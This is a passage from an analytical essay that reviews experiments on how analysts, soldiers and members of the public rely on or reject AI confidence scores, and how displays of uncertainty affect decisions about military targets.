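The best evidence that analysts can produce good numbers comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored more than 1,500 forecasts made by one Canadian strategic assessment unit over about six years. The forecasts were well calibrated and distinguished well between events that happened and events that did not. Mandel explains in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that about 75 per cent of the events to which analysts gave a 75 per cent chance occurred. The errors came mainly from underconfidence, whereas the usual fault in neural networks is overconfidence.

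A larger follow-up, Mandel and Barnes's *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), found much the same. They collected 3,622 forecasts but could code only 2,013, translating the verbal probabilities into numbers. Agencies translate the same words differently. In Mandel's example in Policy Options, "almost certain" means nine chances in ten, which is only "very likely" on ODNI's scale. The forecasting results are encouraging, but Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy and so do not know how good their forecasts are.

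Success at this kind of forecasting may not carry over to combatant scores. One of Mandel's examples is a forecast that neither of two countries would start a war within six months. An analyst can research such a question at length, many such questions are fairly easy for an expert, and everyone knows the answer within six months. An analyst who has ninety seconds to judge whether a man belongs to an armed group may never learn whether she was right, and the man may be trying to mislead her. The Canadian analysts were also stating their own probabilities, which is a different skill from deciding how far to trust a number produced by software.

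When analysts are tired, as in the middle of the night, their sense of certainty may be a poor check on a score. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people who searched for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance at times of day when they were alert, and when they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms.

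### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software more than its accuracy justifies, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice even when it is good. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on both in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, with seven or ten seconds for each. After answering, most participants received advice that was randomly right or wrong, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

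People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI thus seems to make people more willing to defer to it, while more knowledge seems to make them warier. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got them all wrong.

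In the experiment, "high confidence" meant telling participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and "low confidence" meant telling them that the testing was still under way. Participants saw no numerical score, so the results concern an adviser's reputation, not how people read a figure such as 0.73.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a visual guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. Among trials where the advice was wrong, the rates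 were about 8 per cent and 18 per cent respectively, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44 or 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion is the more common problem. This figure is much weaker evidence because it appears to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change. Advice was correct in about half of the trials, so 44 per cent of all trials is nearly nine in ten of those with correct advice. Since the cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, most of these "rejections" were probably cases of agreement.

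The cadets did respond to how the adviser was described, switching in 8.5 per cent of trials when it was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. In the experiment, though, whether the advice was right was random under both descriptions. Soldiers benefit from responding to such a description only if it is true, and a supplier's assurance of "extensive testing" may be false.

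The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, not experienced officers under pressure, and the public had taken the test three years before the cadets did. Even so, the study shows that automation bias varies from person to person, and training may reduce it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference in a simulation of drone strikes. The 135 participants, all civilians, saw a rapid series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which mark it had carried. A humanoid robot gave a random opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

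When the robot gave a different identification, people reversed their own 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of it than those who kept theirs. The difference from the West Point results may be partly due to military training, but the cadets could also look at the aircraft again and compare it with a guide, while the participants in the drone test had only their memory. An analyst who receives a score based on millions of phone records is more like the drone test participants, because she cannot redo the calculation.

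How an analyst reads the number also depends on how much time she has. According to early reports, officers had only seconds to review each target Lavender proposed, but Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong.

People do not always defer to a confident machine. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 373 members of the public judged whether written statements were lies, with help from a program described as 54 or 89 per cent accurate. They followed the more accurate program more closely. But the more confident a verdict was, the further they departed from it, especially if it accused someone of lying. The answer scale may explain part of this effect, since a person who always gives cautious answers will be furthest from the most confident verdicts. Reluctance to accuse could still protect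 some civilians from a mistaken "combatant" label. In the experiment, however, human involvement either worsened the program's performance or made no difference.

### Does showing the program's confidence help?

Confidence figures are supposed to help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this with 131 students who chose uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions each. A program recommended a vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They rejected more bad advice when it was less confident, but they also rejected more good advice, and did no better overall than students who saw no confidence information. In an earlier study of pilots deciding how to respond to ice on the aircraft, confidence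 information made the pilots less prone to automation bias, but many disagreed with all low-confidence advice, including the advice that was right.

A confidence figure can be calibrated and still be of little use for deciding what to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows that people decide better when a program's confidence clearly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In an invented example, two programs each classify 200 people and get 146 of them right, or 73 per cent. The first reports a confidence of 0.73 every time. The second reports 0.88 for 100 people and 0.58 for the other 100, and both figures match how often it is right. An analyst with time to review 100 cases would expect to find 27 of the first program's 54 errors. With the second program, she would expect to find 42 of the 54 by reviewing the cases scored 0.58.

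Better calibration does not automatically change what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed rain forecasts to 150 American online workers and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. A second experiment concerned loans. Correcting the forecasts with isotonic regression was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with them. Decisions followed the forecasts more closely when the researchers also adjusted the displayed figures using prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are. However, people did not report trusting the adjusted forecasts more.

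According to the formula and setting that Nizri and colleagues use, people treat a stated 73 per cent as if it were about 62, so a screen would have to show about 85 to make them act as if it were 73. That correction would be dangerous in targeting because a man with a real probability of 0.73 would appear to pass a written threshold of 0.80. Nobody could later compare the displayed scores with frequencies, either, unless the system had also stored the original scores.

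A person's own impressions can make even a perfectly calibrated score less useful. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play a card game. In each round a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, then saw a program's confidence that it was red and could guess again. For most players the program was perfectly calibrated, but one group saw a misleading selection of cards, with too few red ones when red was more likely than the program indicated and too many when it was less likely. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, this group was at least 15 percentage points less likely to end up with the best guess than groups whose impressions better matched the program's figures. Adjusting the program to account for players' own confidence helped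 by only about two points.

People also tend to be more confident in their decisions when an AI's certainty is high, as participants were in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). An officer who says she is sure after seeing 0.95 may therefore be repeating the score, not confirming it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which a program's observed accuracy influenced people more than its stated confidence. Relying on observed accuracy is sensible where people see results, as in weather forecasting, but analysts who seldom learn what a target really was have little except the stated confidence to go on.

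### A bar or ten dots

Aided target recognition is software that marks possible targets in a soldier's sights or headset and leaves the decision to the soldier. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested three displays in virtual reality with 36 active-duty American soldiers, 29 of whom provided usable data. A figure walked towards the soldier, who had to decide from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. The first display drew only a box around the figure. The second added a bar that filled as the estimated threat rose, and the third added a row of ten dots. The estimate changed up to ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

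Neither the bar nor the dots improved accuracy overall, but they seem to have changed the mistakes soldiers made. When the camouflage was clear and the figure started nearby, soldiers were careful about calling it an enemy, whichever display they used. When it started further away, they remained careful with the plain box but not with the bar or the dots. Of the distant figures that soldiers called enemies, about 18 per cent were friendly with the box, 33 per cent with the dots and 39 per cent with the bar. The sample was small and the margins of error are wide, so these percentages may exaggerate the effect. They still suggest that an uncertainty display can make soldiers less cautious when they cannot see well enough to check it.

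A ten-dot display also loses detail. Scores of 0.73 and 0.66 both fill seven dots, so a soldier could not tell from the dots whether a person's score was above or below a threshold of 0.70.

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* compared ways to add the probabilities from target recognition software to a tactical map. Users understood the situation best when the labels were always visible, rather than shown only when they hovered over a dot. This test also had few participants, and users who understand a map can still make the wrong decision.

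### What else the screen could show

Giving a range would show some of the difference between strong and weak evidence. If 8 of 11 similar people proved to be combatants, the share is 0.73, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 43 to 90 per cent. If the count was 219 of 300, the share is the same, but the interval is 68 to 78 per cent. However, Gardony and colleagues review research showing that even experts often misread simple error bars. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes a study in which hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. A wide range might have the same effect.

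Natural frequencies replace the percentage with a count, as in "of 100 people with this score, 73 were combatants and 27 were civilians". Gardony and colleagues cite evidence that counts communicate uncertainty better than percentages, especially to people who are uncomfortable with numbers, although dots did not clearly help the soldiers in their own study. A count also states the number of civilians explicitly. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute found in a medical setting that emphasising a program's risk of error, instead of its accuracy, reduced the influence of its biases on people's decisions. A targeting display could apply this by showing the 27 civilians first. The counts would have to come from checks on real cases, not from an uncalibrated score.

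The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to show people the reasons behind a recommendation. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiment, students who saw how the program had reached its advice decided faster and more accurately. But Tatasciore and colleagues note that in some earlier studies such information also made people more inclined to agree with the advice, and in one it made them worse at telling good advice from bad. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 49.8 per cent of answers right after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation.

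One likely reason for the difference is that people could check one kind of explanation but not the other. The students could compare the program's reasoning with each vehicle's fuel use and travel time. Similarly, if the screen showed "one intercept, machine-translated, no second source", an analyst could ask a linguist to listen to the recording. A list showing that phone changes contributed 31 per cent of the score would give her nothing to check. The note about the intercept would also come closer to meeting ODNI's requirement that analysts describe the quality of their sources.

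Another remedy is to make analysts record their own judgement before they see the score. Holbrook's participants did this, and they still changed their answer more than half the time when the robot disagreed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt conflicting advice, which helps only if their confidence is justified. An army could also require an analyst who changes her mind to name the new evidence that persuaded her, or to pass the case to a colleague who has not seen the score. These experiments did not test such a rule, and following it would take time that a commander may not have.

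Recording an analyst's first judgement also helps the army measure accuracy, even if it does not stop analysts from deferring to the software. If an analyst writes down 0.40 before the screen shows 0.73, and investigators later establish who the man was, the army can score both numbers. After several hundred such cases, it would know whether its analysts or its software had been better calibrated, and whether analysts who changed their minds were right to.
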